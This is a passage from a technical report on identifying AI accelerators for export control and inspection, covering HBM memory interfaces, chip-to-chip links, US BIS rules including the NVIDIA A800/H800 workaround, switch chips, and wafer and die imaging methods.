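These exceptions are easy to handle because they have little capacity for matrix arithmetic. The A64FX has a TPP of about 216, which gives it more than 4 GB/s of bandwidth per unit of TPP, over 20 times the H100's ratio. A rule that applied only to chips with both HBM and a TPP above some threshold would not cover it. There are also few such designs, so an inspector could examine each one.

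### Accelerators without it

Huawei's Ascend 950PR is the most important current example of an accelerator with ordinary memory. Epoch AI infers that its memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, since Huawei was mass-producing the chip in early 2026, when the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. The memory may instead be a custom design that CXMT made for Huawei.

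Western firms use ordinary memory for commercial reasons. Qualcomm announced its AI200 accelerator for 2026 with 768 GB of LPDDR per card, and Intel announced a data-centre GPU, code-named Crescent Island, with 160 GB of LPDDR5X and first samples due in the second half of that year. Both products are meant for running trained models. NVIDIA sells a data-centre card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, with 96 GB of GDDR7. It uses the same GB202 die as the RTX 5090 gaming card, so an inspector could not tell the two products apart by the die alone.

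HBM is also scarce. Epoch AI reports that even NVIDIA, which has the largest share of supply, is reducing the memory specification of its next flagship GPU because of cost and shortages. An accelerator without HBM is therefore no more suspicious than one with small dies.

### What training would lose

Even when a chip reuses numbers from its on-chip memory, training needs a fast connection to DRAM. For example, multiplying a layer's 4,096 × 4,096 weights by a batch of 4,096 inputs requires 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiply-accumulates, which the H100 can do in 0.14 milliseconds. With 16-bit numbers, the weights, inputs and outputs take up 34 MB each. The H100's HBM can move all three in 0.03 milliseconds, well within the time the multiplication takes. Moving them at a server processor's 600 GB/s would take 0.17 milliseconds, so the multipliers would be idle part of the time.

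Training a model is more demanding than this, because the chip also has to save the results of each layer, read them back to calculate the corrections, and then update every weight. These steps move a lot of data and do little arithmetic. If they triple the traffic, HBM moves the data in 0.09 milliseconds and still keeps up with the chip. The server memory takes 0.5 milliseconds, which limits the chip to about 28 per cent of its speed.

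A designer could use GDDR instead, and this works well for a chip of modest power, as the RTX 5090's ratio in the table suggests. Larger chips are harder to supply this way, because the number of lines on a circuit board hardly grows. With 512 lines at 32 Gb/s, a chip would get 2,048 GB/s. At the H100's ratio of bandwidth to computing power, that is enough for a TPP of about 9,700, roughly 60 per cent of the H100's. At the B300's lower ratio, it is enough for about 13,800. A B300 with this memory would have only a quarter of its present bandwidth.

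Capacity is also a problem. Training a model with 70 billion weights takes about 840 GB of memory if the chips store 16-bit weights and gradients, plus two 32-bit running averages for each weight, as common training methods do. Storing that much data takes at least 11 H100s with 80 GB each or 27 RTX 5090s with 32 GB each, and the RTX 5090s would have to exchange data constantly over much slower links.

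Without HBM, a designer can still build a training chip, but not one much more powerful than the H100 from 2022. A developer limited to such chips would need several times as many as a rival using Blackwell or Rubin. An HBM interface is therefore a reliable marker of the most powerful accelerators but a weak marker of less powerful ones. The performance level above which a chip needs HBM will rise slowly as GDDR improves.

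### Why some inference needs less

Running a trained model, or inference, has two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip reads the user's prompt. It has all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so it can fetch each weight once and use it for every token. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each token.

The Ascend 950PR does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights and a prompt of 2,000 tokens, prefill takes about 280 trillion operations, or 0.28 seconds. Reading the weights once at 1,600 GB/s takes 0.044 seconds, less than a sixth as long, so faster memory would hardly shorten prefill.

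During decode, each new token needs only 140 billion operations, which take 0.14 milliseconds, but the chip still spends 44 milliseconds reading the weights. Its multipliers would be idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Serving hundreds of users together greatly reduces the idle time, since they share each reading of the weights. Some idle time remains because the chip also has to read a separate record of every conversation.

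Epoch AI says Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, a version of the same compute die meant for decode. An inspector could not tell from the compute wafers which version they were for. Huawei's published memory specifications for later generations, up to 2029, show no plan to continue with ordinary memory, which suggests that it uses LPDDR because it has to.

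### When the interface is on another die

Some accelerators use HBM but have no HBM PHY on the compute die. In AMD's MI300X, the PHYs and the large cache are on the dies underneath the compute dies. The dense matrix arithmetic is therefore on the compute wafers, and the HBM interface is on separate base wafers.

Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA is developing its own base dies for HBM stacks, which will take over some of the memory control that the compute die now does. NVIDIA claims that this leaves 25 per cent more area on the compute die for other uses, raises bandwidth by 30 per cent over HBM4E and cuts the memory's power use by 15 per cent. These gains are large enough that other companies will probably follow. If designers eventually stack DRAM directly on the processor, the connections can spread over the whole face of the die, which may then have no PHY at its edge.

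The Semiconductor Industry Association touched on this problem when it asked to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. The exemption it proposed would not cover chips with HBM or "HBM equivalent capability (e.g., die-to-die connection)". Including die-to-die connections is sound because a small compute die with a fast link to an interface die can use HBM as well as a die with its own PHY.

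As worded, though, the phrase is too broad, because the small compute dies in an AMD EPYC server processor also have such connections and would lose the exemption. A limit on memory bandwidth per die would better separate them from the compute dies in AMD's MI300X accelerator. The EPYC's 16 compute dies share about 600 GB/s, or less than 40 GB/s each, while the MI300X's eight share 5,300 GB/s, or about 660 GB/s each. A limit of a few hundred gigabytes per second per die would fall between them, but a foundry would need the design file or the designer's assurance to apply it.

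### The US controls on memory

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to control HBM itself in December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send HBM to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications from companies based there with a presumption of denial. The rule covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density", the bandwidth of a stack or package divided by its area, above 2 GB/s per square millimetre.

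Bandwidth density distinguishes types of memory much better than performance density distinguishes types of logic chip. An HBM3 stack of about 110 mm² reaches 7.4 GB/s per mm², while a GDDR7 package of about 168 mm², with 32 lines at 32 Gb/s, reaches less than 0.8. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. Because the limit is on density instead of total bandwidth, buyers cannot avoid it by ordering more, smaller stacks. The rule applies whether or not the memory follows the industry's HBM standard.

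The BIS memory control includes HBM permanently attached to a logic die that serves as a control interface and contains a PHY. It excludes packages of HBM and logic whose main function is processing, because the TPP and performance-density limits already apply to them. The November 2026 limit on computing power that foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies excludes separate HBM, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

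A licence exception lets US and allied companies send HBM with less than 3.3 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre to packaging plants in the controlled countries. By the same calculation, this covers HBM2 but not HBM2E. The designer of the finished product must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging plant. Unless the plant belongs to a company from the United States or one of a group of mostly allied countries, it must return the finished packages, and the exporter must check that they contain as many stacks as it sent.

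A discrepancy above 1 per cent counts as a warning sign. The exporter must resolve it before shipping anything more to that designer or plant, or report it to BIS within 60 days of finding it. BIS expected about ten such reports a year. Blank Rome's *BIS Issues Significant New Round of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024) describes a temporary general licence for some HBM exports, valid until the end of 2026.

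This is a small working example of the material accounting that nuclear inspectors do. The 1 per cent margin is fairly tight, but on a shipment of a million stacks it would allow 10,000 to go missing, enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each.

### Watching the memory makers

HBM is easier to recognise at a memory plant than an accelerator is at a foundry, because HBM dies have thousands of through-silicon vias and ordinary DRAM dies have few or none. BIS relied on this difference when it rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM, which determines which memory plants face stricter controls.

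The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) slides *Updates on Semiconductor Controls* trace the change in definition. The December 2024 definition used memory cell area and bits per square millimetre, but a plant could stay within those limits and still make dies for HBM3. In January 2025 BIS tightened both limits so that only HBM2 dies would pass. To distinguish HBM2 from memory for other purposes, it added a third criterion, more than 3,000 vias per die. An inspector in a memory plant could apply this test to a single wafer without knowing the customer or the final product.

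Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. They argue that this concentration, along with TSMC's dominance in advanced logic and packaging, makes it feasible to monitor AI chip production or, in the worst case, halt it. Because an accelerator with HBM needs a known number of stacks, monitors could compare the number of stacks leaving the memory plants with the number of accelerators companies declare.

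A count of HBM stacks would miss accelerators that use ordinary memory and chips that run from on-chip SRAM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them 950PRs, which use ordinary memory. Each 950PR has about half the TPP of an H100, so together they account for over 40 per cent of Huawei's computing power that year. The count would miss very little of NVIDIA's output, which consists mostly of Blackwell and Rubin chips.

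The other gap is memory made or stored outside the three companies' control. Epoch AI reports that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls. The Ascend 910C uses eight 16 GB stacks, for a total of 128 GB, so the stockpile would be enough for about 1.25 million of them. A teardown of the 910C found stacks from Samsung and SK hynix. Monitoring that began today would first need an inventory of existing stacks, which are small and easy to store.

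Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, just as Chinese production grows. CXMT is the main producer, and a smaller company, XMC, has also started production. Epoch AI uses estimates that put CXMT's HBM output at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its computing output would stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's until 2028.

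The claim that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory is already slightly out of date, and it will be more so by 2030, when Epoch AI expects several other Chinese manufacturers to have meaningful capacity. There would still be only a handful of companies, few enough to inspect. But US rules affect Chinese plants only through the equipment and technology those plants buy from abroad, so counting the memory stacks they make would require an agreement that includes China.

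## Links between chips

Developers spread the training of a large model across many chips, which constantly exchange results over the links between them. These links are the last of the five candidate features. The US government included link speed in its legal test for AI chips in 2022 and removed that criterion a year later.

### What the chips send each other

Developers can divide a model between chips in several ways, some of which need far more communication than others. Suppose eight H100s train a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, processing 4,096 tokens at a time, and the model represents each token as 8,192 numbers.

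In pipeline parallelism, each chip gets ten consecutive layers. It needs at least 72 milliseconds to process the tokens, and then sends 67 MB of results to the next chip. An ordinary data-centre network connection of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 50 GB/s, delivers them in 1.3 milliseconds. However, some chips sit idle at the start and end of each training step, while the pipeline fills and empties.

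In tensor parallelism, all eight chips share every layer. Each chip does its arithmetic for a layer in 0.9 milliseconds, but finishes with only a partial sum for every output. The chips must then add these sums together, usually twice per layer, and with a common method each chip sends about 235 MB per layer. H100s joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's own link, can exchange this data in 0.5 milliseconds. *FlexLink* (2025) gives 64 GB/s each way as the speed of the current form of PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection inside computers. At that speed the exchange takes 3.7 milliseconds, about four times as long as the arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against splitting layers over more than two GPUs in servers that have only PCIe.

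Large training runs combine these methods. They use tensor parallelism within small groups of closely linked chips and slower connections between groups. The cluster in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) has eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs in each NVLink group. Each GPU can send 900 GB/s to the rest of its group but only about 100 GB/s to the rest of the cluster.

*TRANSIT* (2026) measured the effect of slower network connections by cutting their speed from 400 to 100 Gb/s while keeping the training job the same. A group of 24 GPUs that split the weights among themselves and fetched them as needed lost a third of its training speed. A group of 16 that also used tensor parallelism lost nearly 60 per cent.

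### How a SerDes works

Inside a chip, data moves along thousands of parallel wires that each change value one or two billion times a second. A package has too few connections to continue all those wires outside, so a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) takes a group of parallel bits and sends them one after another over a single pair of wires, at a rate many times faster than that of each on-chip wire. A matching circuit on the other chip turns the stream back into parallel data.

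Current SerDes use four voltage levels instead of two, so every symbol carries two bits. The H100 sends 50 billion symbols a second on each lane, which gives 100 Gb/s. Each NVLink connection has two lanes in each direction, and the H100 has 18 connections:

18 × 2 lanes × 100 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 450 GB/s each way.

NVIDIA adds the two directions together and advertises 900 GB/s.

Copper weakens fast signals more than slow ones, and neighbouring wires interfere with each other. The receiver therefore needs circuits to undo the distortion, and these take up area and power. Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* that above 100 billion symbols a second, copper traces on a circuit board carry a signal only tens of centimetres. Signals travel further in cables, and Broadcom's product manager for switch chips told Gazettabyte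 that the company's newest chip can drive plain copper cables up to two metres long.

### Competition for the edge of the die

Designers usually put both SerDes and the interfaces to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the edge of the die. On the H100, the memory interfaces take both long sides, so NVLink and PCIe share the short ones, which are about 26 mm each. Huang and colleagues describe memory stacks as taking up nearly the whole perimeter of an accelerator package, with gaps of a few millimetres for everything else.

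A designer who wants more link bandwidth must use faster lanes, give up some memory, or make the package larger. NVIDIA's last two generations, Blackwell and Rubin, have total link bandwidths of 1.8 TB/s and 3.6 TB/s, counting both directions. At 200 Gb/s per lane, these would take 72 and 144 lanes.

### Links inside a package

Two dies in the same package sit within a few millimetres of each other, so they can exchange data over thousands of short, slow wires without the circuits that repair a distorted signal. NVIDIA puts the bandwidth between Blackwell's two compute dies at 10 TB/s, more than five times that of the package's NVLink connections. Such a link uses roughly half a picojoule per bit, compared with about five for a SerDes built for cables. At 10 TB/s, the in-package link would draw about 40 watts and the SerDes about 400.

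Die-to-die links take up little enough silicon that two-die accelerators are normal, but their share of the area rises quickly when a designer uses more and smaller dies. If each link needs a strip 1 mm deep on both dies along the edge where they meet, the strips take about 5 per cent of the area of an 800 mm² processor made of two square dies. That rises to 14 per cent with four square dies and 25 per cent with eight. Each of the eight dies would be 100 mm², about the size of a phone chip, so a designer trying to disguise an accelerator by using dies of that size would lose about a quarter of the silicon to links and also have to pay for a larger package.

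Die-to-die links, which the EPYC's compute dies also have, tell an inspector only that a die is part of a larger product.

### Link speed across the comparison chips

The table's figures combine both directions and exclude connections to memory. The NVLink figures for the H100 and Blackwell come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The others are makers' specifications, except the A19 Pro's, which is an estimate. The last column repeats each chip's total processing performance (TPP).

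| Chip | Main links | Bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | Ethernet | 25,600 | close to zero |
| NVIDIA Rubin | NVLink | 3,600 | above the B300's |
| NVIDIA B300 | NVLink | 1,800 | 54,000 |
| AMD EPYC 9005 | PCIe | about 1,000 | about 700 |
| NVIDIA H100 | NVLink | 900 | 15,832 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Huawei's own | about 780 | 12,800 |
| Groq LPU, first generation | Groq's own | 480 | 6,000 |
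| NVIDIA GB202 (gaming) | PCIe | 128 | about 6,700 |
| Apple A19 Pro (phone) | storage, modem, USB | a few | about 280 (neural engine only) |

Ranked by link speed alone, a switch chip would be far ahead of every accelerator, and a server processor would be ahead of the H100. But link speed does separate gaming chips from most accelerators, which the other features do badly. Gamers rarely use more than one GPU, and NVIDIA has not put NVLink on a gaming die since the generation of the RTX 3090, released in 2020.

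### The 600 GB/s limit

In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate, counting both directions, of 600 GB/s or more to chips other than volatile memory. Connections to HBM or graphics memory therefore didn't count. The chip also had to reach 4,800 on an early version of TPP, a measure of computing power. Officials were to use the highest transfer rate that the maker claimed in a manual or brochure.

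NVIDIA's A100, then its main data-centre chip, had 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and a TPP of 4,992, so it just met both thresholds. A second list, with much lower thresholds, covered chips with at least 150 GB/s of link bandwidth or fairly modest computing power. It mattered mainly for exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

The combined test misclassifies only one chip in the table, Groq's, whose link bandwidth is slightly under 600 GB/s even with PCIe included. It correctly identifies Rubin, the B300, the H100 and the Ascend 910C as AI accelerators. It excludes the switch chip and the EPYC, which pass the link limit but have too little arithmetic performance, and GB202, which has enough arithmetic performance but too little link bandwidth.

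### The A800 and H800

Nvidia responded by selling versions of its chips with slower links, including the A800. The company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that the A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. Nvidia's data sheet lists the A800's NVLink bandwidth as 400 GB/s. The company also said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, which addresses the rule's wording about programmable chips.

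The H800, a version of the H100, followed in 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported an estimate of about 300 GB/s for its chip-to-chip bandwidth, and NVIDIA declined to describe how it differed from the H100. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which trained models on the H800, gives 400 GB/s in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) and adds that NVIDIA also reduced the chip's 64-bit arithmetic performance.

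In *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, HotHardware asked whether NVIDIA had left room to sell a 500 GB/s version later. The export rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs, so PCIe counted toward the limit along with NVLink. NVLink bandwidth comes in steps of 50 GB/s, and an A800 with 500 GB/s of NVLink would have totaled 564 GB/s, still within the limit. The H800 has faster PCIe and already totaled 528 GB/s, so it had room for only one more NVLink link.

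The A800 almost certainly uses the A100's silicon. An analyst quoted by HotHardware called it a repackaged A100, and *NVIDIA A800 SXM4 80 GB videocard review*, a page in a specification database, lists it with the same 54.2-billion-transistor die. Both relied on specifications rather than an opened chip. The timing is better evidence, because NVIDIA was selling the A800 within weeks of the rule, and a new die takes a year or longer to design.

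The evidence for the H800 is similar but weaker. DeepSeek says only that the H800 has the same architecture as the H100. NVIDIA reportedly reused the H100 die for the later H20, and it had no obvious reason to make a separate die for the H800.

NVIDIA has not published how it limited the links. Manufacturers commonly set such limits by blowing tiny fuses on the die during testing, which is permanent, or through firmware, which a determined owner may be able to change. HotHardware compared the A800's limit to the lock NVIDIA had put on gaming cards to deter cryptocurrency mining. Miners had found ways around that lock by 2022.

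### Training with less than half the link speed

DeepSeek's paper describes the effects of the cut in unusual detail. In the eight-chip example above, an H800 sending 200 GB/s each way would need 1.2 milliseconds per layer to exchange partial sums, longer than the arithmetic takes. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it was inefficient at this speed, and relied more on pipelines. It also gave every eight-GPU server eight 400 Gb/s network connections.

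The engineers then changed the model to suit the hardware. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts, in most of its layers, and sends each token to eight of them. If those eight were on different servers, each token would cross the slow network eight times. The engineers put 32 experts on each server and limited every token to experts on at most four servers, which halves the maximum to four crossings. NVLink then passes the token to the right GPUs within each server. Sending these tokens as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers halved the traffic again.

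During training, these measures used up to 20 of each GPU's roughly 130 compute blocks for communication instead of the model's arithmetic. The cluster was fairly small, at just over 2,000 GPUs. Still, DeepSeek trained a strong model on chips with 44 per cent of the H100's link speed, so a limit of this kind slows a capable developer but does not stop it.

### Why the limit disappeared

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reached much the same conclusion in its October 2023 rule, explaining that chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS states in a summary that the new rule removes "interconnect bandwidth" as a parameter. In one reply to a public comment in the rule, BIS says it "retains" the transfer-rate parameter, but the new control text in the same document contains no link speed.

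Without the link condition, the A800's TPP of 4,992 was high enough to bring it under export controls, and the H800's was far over the limit. In the same rule, BIS added a performance density limit aimed at smaller chips.

For its next China chip, the H20, NVIDIA restored NVLink to the full 900 GB/s and cut arithmetic performance instead, according to Tom's Hardware. The company seems to have switched off whichever part the rule at the time measured.

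Link speed has since become a criterion for US export controls again. In April 2025 NVIDIA told investors that the US government now required a licence to send China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government imposed this requirement through a notice to NVIDIA and did not change the published limits.

An H800 would have looked like an H100 on the wafer, as would an H20, so an inspector in the plant would have flagged it. But a test of the finished H800, or its data sheet, would have shown that it was within the 2022 limits. A chipmaker can therefore get an accelerator through a product test by switching off a feature, but not through a wafer inspection.

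### Switch chips

Of the other logic chips, switch chips are the most similar to accelerators on this feature. The table compares three generations of Broadcom switch chips with the NVSwitch chip that connects H100s.

| Chip | Process | Construction | SerDes lanes | Throughput each way (Tb/s) | Transistors (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 4 | 7 nm | one die | 512 at 50 Gb/s | 25.6 | over 31 |
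| Tomahawk 5 | 5 nm | one die | 512 at 100 Gb/s | 51.2 | unpublished |
| Tomahawk 6 | 3 nm | core die plus SerDes chiplets | 512 at 200 Gb/s or 1,024 at 100 Gb/s | 102.4 | unpublished |
| NVSwitch for the H100 | 5 nm class | one die, 294 mm² | 128 at 100 Gb/s | 12.8 | 25.1 |

Switch chips can be as large as accelerators. Broadcom doesn't publish die areas, but according to TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip*, the Tomahawk 4 has more than 31 billion transistors. They would take up at least 340 mm² at the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The chip uses a process from 2018, but because it has more than 30 billion transistors, foundries would now have to presume it was a restricted AI chip if Broadcom were not an approved designer.

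Broadcom moved the Tomahawk 6's SerDes onto separate dies around a central one. The product manager told Gazettabyte that the chip's two versions use the same core die, which processes the packets, and differ only in the surrounding chiplets. He also said that no existing package was nearly large enough for more than 1,000 SerDes. ServeTheHome's *The Massive Size of Broadcom Tomahawk 6 102.4T Switch Chips* found that the two versions have visibly different package sizes.

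The inside of a switch chip differs much more from an accelerator's. The chip reads the address on each packet, looks up a port in a table and holds the packet until the port is free. The Tomahawk 5's buffer of about 165 MB holds only 26 microseconds of traffic at full speed. Switching packets doesn't require many multipliers, so an inspector would find a central block of memory and lookup tables surrounded by SerDes, rather than an accelerator's repeated compute blocks.

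US officials classify switches by type of equipment instead of measured performance. The 2022 export rule counted moving and shifting bits as operations, so one commenter worried that a switch could reach the limit. BIS replied that it had not meant to cover telecommunications equipment and would not classify a switch as a computer. TPP, which counts only multiply-and-add operations, has since removed most of the ambiguity.

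Many switch chips nevertheless go into AI clusters. Broadcom's manager said that demand shifted from general data centres to AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that AI customers want networks to run close to full capacity, not at the usual 60 to 70 per cent. A Tomahawk 6 can connect 512 accelerators directly. Two layers of 512-port switches can connect 512 × 512 ÷ 2, or about 131,000, because half of the first layer's ports connect to accelerators. The manager's figure is 128,000. According to Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch*, the chip is shipping in production volume. A treaty body might want to count such chips, because large orders are a sign of large clusters.

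Some switches, such as NVIDIA's NVSwitch chips, can also add up the partial sums from several GPUs as the data passes through. In the eight-chip example, each GPU would then send its 67 MB once, instead of sending 117 MB in pieces to its neighbours. Addition needs far less circuitry than matrix multiplication, so these switches are still easy to tell from accelerators by their arithmetic circuits.

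### Optical links and separate link dies

Optical fibre avoids the losses of copper, and companies are moving the parts that convert electrical signals into light closer to the chip. In co-packaged optics, these parts sit in the same package as the die, millimetres away from it. Broadcom made a co-packaged version of the Tomahawk 5 and offers one of the Tomahawk 6.

*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) explains that designers used to worry about bandwidth per millimetre of die edge, but bandwidth per square millimetre matters more now that light can leave vertically. It gives the current requirement as more than 0.5 Tb/s per mm². At that density, the B300's 1.8 TB/s would need less than 30 mm² of optical circuits. These would not have to sit at an edge, so an inspector could not look only there.

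*Photonic Fabric Platform for AI Accelerators* (2025) describes a module from the US company Celestial AI, with a chip and two HBM stacks on an interposer that carries light as well as electricity. The module also includes a network switch. Sixteen modules share up to 32 TB of memory.

Designers can also keep electrical links and move the SerDes to another die, as Broadcom did with the Tomahawk 6 and NVIDIA with Rubin's input and output circuits. The design study *Panel-Scale Reconfigurable Photonic Interconnects for Scalable AI Computation* (2025) describes a compute die that sends data over 224 short links at 32 Gb/s each to two SerDes dies, which forward it over 64 links at 112 Gb/s each. Both steps carry about 7.2 Tb/s. A wafer of these compute dies has short-range interfaces like those on an EPYC die, but no long-distance SerDes.

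The motive is again commercial, since SerDes shrink little on newer processes and take up expensive compute silicon. DeepSeek's engineers, who are customers for these chips, asked for network adapters on a separate die in the package to cut delays.

### Which accelerators can do without fast links

A chip for training the largest models needs fast links, though DeepSeek's experience suggests that cutting their speed by about half is tolerable. Slowing them to the speed of PCIe would be much worse, because developers would have to give up tensor parallelism and rely on pipelines, or use fewer chips and make each do more.

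The *TRANSIT* experiments used the second approach, moving part of the training data into the servers' ordinary memory so that eight GPUs could do a job that normally took 16. With slow 100 Gb/s connections, each of the eight ran 44 per cent faster than each of the 16 had. Together, the 16 were still about 40 per cent faster, so the method needs fewer chips but makes training take longer.

Links matter much less for running a trained model. A model that fits on one chip needs no links to other accelerators, and NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 data-centre card has no NVLink. Separate cards can serve many users at once because different users' requests don't depend on each other.

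Chips that keep the whole model in on-chip memory are a partial exception, because each model is split across many of them. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 Groq 3 chips. If each chip passes its result to the next, it sends only about 16 kilobytes per token, which even a low-bandwidth link can carry. The delay of each transfer matters more. One microsecond per hop would add 0.14 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 0.47 milliseconds, so these chips need low-delay links. An inspector who looked only for high bandwidth could miss these chips.

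## What an inspector can see on a wafer, a bare die and a packaged chip

The stage of production determines how many of the five features an inspector can see. On a finished wafer, more than a dozen layers of metal wiring cover the transistors. In a package, an accelerator's die normally sits face down, with a heat sink against its back.

Most published research on looking inside chips comes from hardware security, where researchers must trace nearly every wire to check whether a factory has added a malicious circuit. An inspector who only wants to know a chip's purpose can use much coarser images, so the inspector's task is faster and less error-prone than this research suggests.

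### Cutting lanes and bumps on a finished wafer

Strips of silicon, usually no more than about 0.1 mm wide, separate the dies on a wafer so that a saw can cut between them. The distance from one strip to the next gives the size of the die. An inspector can measure it in minutes with an ordinary microscope, without touching the wafer. An error of 0.1 mm in both the length and width of an H100-sized die changes the area by less than 1 per cent.

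Counting the dies on a wafer gives a rough idea of their size. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 650 dies the size of the A19 Pro, but only 63 the size of the H100 and about 70 the size of the GB202. If a wafer carries several designs, the inspector has to measure each design in the repeating pattern.

The solder bumps show what kinds of connection the die will have. A light microscope resolves about half a micrometre, a hundredth of the distance between microbumps, so their spacing and position are easy to see. If the wafer leaves the foundry before anyone adds bumps, the metal pads where they will go already have the same spacing. A long field of fine, closely spaced pads along the edge of a die means either high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or a link to another logic die.

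The lanes and bumps don't show the multipliers or the on-chip memory, but images from earlier in production could. Foundries scan wafers for defects as they make them, and a scan taken before the wiring goes on would show the memory blocks clearly. An inspector with access to a few half-finished wafers wouldn't have to take any chip apart. The published research starts from finished chips, so it is unclear how well an outsider could read such scans.

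### Infrared light through the back

Silicon blocks visible light but lets infrared through at wavelengths above about 1.1 micrometres. The wiring is on the front of the die, so an infrared microscope pointed at the back can show the transistor layer. The finest detail it can show is about λ ÷ 2NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With a typical lens (NA = 0.7) this is about 0.8 micrometres. A small silicon lens pressed against the chip can raise NA to about 2.5, which reduces this to about 0.2 micrometres.

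Infrared imaging is too coarse to show single transistors or memory cells, but it can show a chip's floor plan. One megabyte of SRAM on a 3-nanometre process covers about 0.25 mm², a square half a millimetre wide. At a rough estimate of 10,000 transistors per multiply-accumulate unit (MAC), the arithmetic in one H100 tensor core would fill a square about 0.23 mm wide. Infrared can resolve areas of this size, but the inspector would still have to recognise the processor by its repeated compute blocks and the memory inside them.

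An infrared scan takes minutes to hours and leaves the chip working, although a rough surface may need polishing first. It also works on many finished products once the heat sink is removed, because the back of the die faces up.

### Taking the die apart

Analysts strip a chip to see its circuits. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and describes the usual procedure. Analysts dissolve a plastic package in acid or mill off a metal lid. They often cut straight through one chip to learn how thick each layer is and what it is made of. They then remove the layers of another chip one at a time by etching, polishing or bombarding it with ions, and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins the overlapping pictures and lines up the layers.

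An electron microscope can resolve details a few nanometres across, fine enough to show any wire on a current chip. Removing the chip's layers to image them destroys the sample, and mistakes can't be undone, so a perfect result takes several copies of the chip. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparation and imaging can take weeks to months.

Imaging time depends heavily on how much of the die the analyst photographs. If a microscope records one pixel for every 5 nanometres and spends a microsecond on each, a single layer of an H100, whose 814 mm² die has about 33 trillion such pixels, takes more than a year. Accelerators are much quicker to sample than their size suggests, because they repeat the same compute block many times. The H100 has 144 copies, and one copy covers at most 5.7 mm² and takes less than three days per layer. At 100 nanometres per pixel, which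 still shows the outlines of memory and logic, the whole die takes about 23 hours per layer.

Published work lags well behind current manufacturing. Karadağ and colleagues compared the processes in 40 papers and found that most dealt with chips from the 180- to 28-nanometre generations. Only four covered chips with fin-shaped transistors, the kind in the H100, and none covered the newer gate-all-around transistors. Commercial laboratories can evidently do more, since TechInsights has taken apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, a 7-nanometre-class chip. But Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency can't independently check a contractor's results when the tools and data are proprietary, and a state accused of secretly making accelerators would surely raise the same objection.

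### From pictures to function

To recognise a circuit in such images, software first has to find the wires and transistors and turn them into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It then has to work out what groups of gates do.

Gehrmann and colleagues adapted Segment Anything Model 2, a general image-recognition model from Meta, to identify wires, using pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips made on processes from 200 to 20 nanometres. Their error measure counts only mistakes that change the circuit, such as a broken wire or a false join, and ignores slightly wrong outlines. After training on seven of the chips, the software had an error rate of 0.72 per cent on new pictures of those chips and 5.53 per cent on the other seven. The best earlier method they could reproduce had error rates of 4.44 and 22.25 per cent.

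An inspector looking for a covert design would usually be examining an unseen chip, so the 5.53 per cent figure is the relevant one. It is too high for an accurate netlist of a whole processor, but less of a problem for a matrix-multiply array, where the inspector can photograph a hundred copies of the same multiplier and compare them. This should remove most random mistakes, though not those the software makes in every copy, for instance where two wires are too close to separate.

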